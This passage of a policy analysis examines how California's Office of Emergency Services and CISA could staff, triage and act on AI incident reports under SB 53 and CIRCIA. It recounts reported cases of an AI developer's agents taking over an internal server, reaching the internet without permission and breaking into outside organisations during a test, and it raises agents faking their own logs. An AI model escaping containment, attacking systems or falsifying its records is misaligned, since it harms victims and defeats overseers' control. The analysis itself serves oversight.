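An early notice helps only if someone competent reads it promptly. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026). It was also finishing the CIRCIA rule and setting up a new structure for working with industry. The new staff should help, but they may still be learning their jobs when the first mandatory reports arrive.

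California's Office of Emergency Services is a suitable place to send reports because it has a cybersecurity center. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw, state law requires the center to have a Cyber Incident Response Team that leads in detecting and responding to cyber threats across the state. In August, the Governor of California (2026) listed expanding the center's role as a threat intelligence hub among the state's recent steps.

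A cybersecurity team that can trace an intruder through a network may not know how to tell whether an AI agent has faked its own logs. The state has begun to hire people who know about AI policy. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. One hire is weak evidence about the whole office, though, and the state does not seem to have published how many people read AI reports or how many reports it has received.

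Secrecy rules could also slow a response. SB 53 requires the office to limit access to reports on the internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know, according to Counsel Stack. This reasonably protects trade secrets and sensitive details about dangerous models. But an analyst cannot connect two reports without access to both, so the office should decide in advance who on the response team may read the restricted reports.

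#### How many reports would there be?

The number of reports depends heavily on whether companies must report near misses. A hospital study cited by Wei and Heim found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, or between four and five for every harmful one. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

If AI developers had 20 harmful incidents in a year, the healthcare ratios would imply between about 90 and 6,000 near misses. One or two people could read 90 reports carefully, but 6,000 would mean reading more than 16 every day. An agency therefore cannot use those ratios to decide how many staff it needs. It could start with a narrow category of near misses, such as a model getting past a control, and widen it after seeing how many reports arrive.

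During the consultation on CIRCIA, some critics also warned that CISA's proposed definition would flood the agency with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026). Too many reports can slow the response to the few that matter. And if an agency passes on too many false alarms, the companies that receive them may stop paying attention.

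Duplicate reports take up time for both companies and agencies. A single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). Wei and Heim cite earlier work that found at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rules into the existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

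AI rules could add to the number of reports agencies receive. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might lead to separate reports from the developer, the victim and the maker of the flawed software. The agency would want all of them, since each company knows something different. But it would have to recognize that they describe the same event, which a shared incident number would make easier.

#### How should an agency decide what to read first?

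*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and coauthors, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Triage means deciding which reports need attention first. Under the state's approach, introduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the government trusts companies to manage their own risks but checks what they say. A backlog of unread reports would undermine that check.

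A simple way to sort reports is by what would happen if the agency waited:

- If the activity is continuing, or stolen passwords still work, someone should call the company immediately.
- If other organizations have the same weakness, the agency should warn them that day.
- If neither is true, the report can wait for a weekly review.

An official could do this in minutes with a baseline report, because it covers whether the activity is continuing, who is affected and what the suspected cause is. With only SB 53's four required items, the official would probably have to call the company for those details, which would use up some of the time the early report had saved.

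### Do agencies need real-time data to spot trends?

One argument for fast reporting is that an agency can see patterns that no single company can. On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed incident form for this purpose. It has questions about the type of incident and uses the standard MITRE ATT&CK labels for what the attacker did. According to Mascellino, CISA expects the better data to help it connect related activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that what one organization detects helps protect others.

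Earlier reports could let agencies respond faster to an attack in progress. If three companies report connections from the same server one morning, CISA can warn a fourth company that afternoon. If the reports arrive two weeks later, CISA can only tell the fourth company to check for damage.

Agencies can spot longer trends without such fast reports. OpenAI's agents apparently attacked RubyGems in early May and reached the internet without permission later that month. An agency that received reports of both within 15 days would have had them by mid-June, about a month before the Hugging Face breach. To see the pattern, it would have needed complete reports that named the developer, and OpenAI may not have known at the time that its agents were attacking RubyGems.

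The form could also miss part of the pattern. MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers' behavior, so it works well for a break-in but has no obvious label for a false tip or an unwanted visa application. To count those, an agency would need to ask what the AI was supposed to be doing and how it went beyond that.

### What can an agency do with an early report?

An agency that learns of an incident early can warn other targets, ask other developers to look for the same problem, or order the company to contain it, though agencies' powers vary considerably.

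| Action | What the agency needs to know | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Warn other targets | How the attacker got in, and who else is exposed | CISA, which already warns infrastructure operators |
| Ask other developers to check | The flaw or behavior to look for | Any agency can ask, but California cannot share one developer's report with the others. The European AI Office can formally request information |
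| Order containment | Which system is involved, and whether the danger continues | SB 53 gives California no such power. The federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but has no settled process for doing so |

Issuing warnings requires the least authority and would probably bring the largest benefit. CISA could have told other users of JFrog's software to restrict access to it without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Asking other developers to check their logs also takes little effort and might have uncovered more incidents like the Australian one.

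Containment orders would matter less in the many cases where the company has already stopped the activity by the time it reports. There was nothing left to contain in Philadelphia, and OpenAI fully blocked its test on July 20, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face, before any order could have arrived.

An agency's best opportunity to prevent harm came earlier, after OpenAI found on July 5 that its agents had taken over an internal server. If the takeover had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have required a notice by July 8, a day after the test restarted and three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 24-hour deadline would have required one by July 6, leaving a day before the restart for someone to ask whether OpenAI had closed the agents' route to the internet.

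Even then, the agency could not have warned Hugging Face, because it would not have known that Hugging Face was the target. OpenAI could also have ignored the question and restarted the test. The November recommendations that California's governor announced would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but officials might not have considered a compromised server inside one company an emergency. A more useful power that week would have been to keep a test paused until the company had shown that its containment worked. Using that power would also have delayed OpenAI's research, so the agency would have needed someone who could check the repairs quickly.
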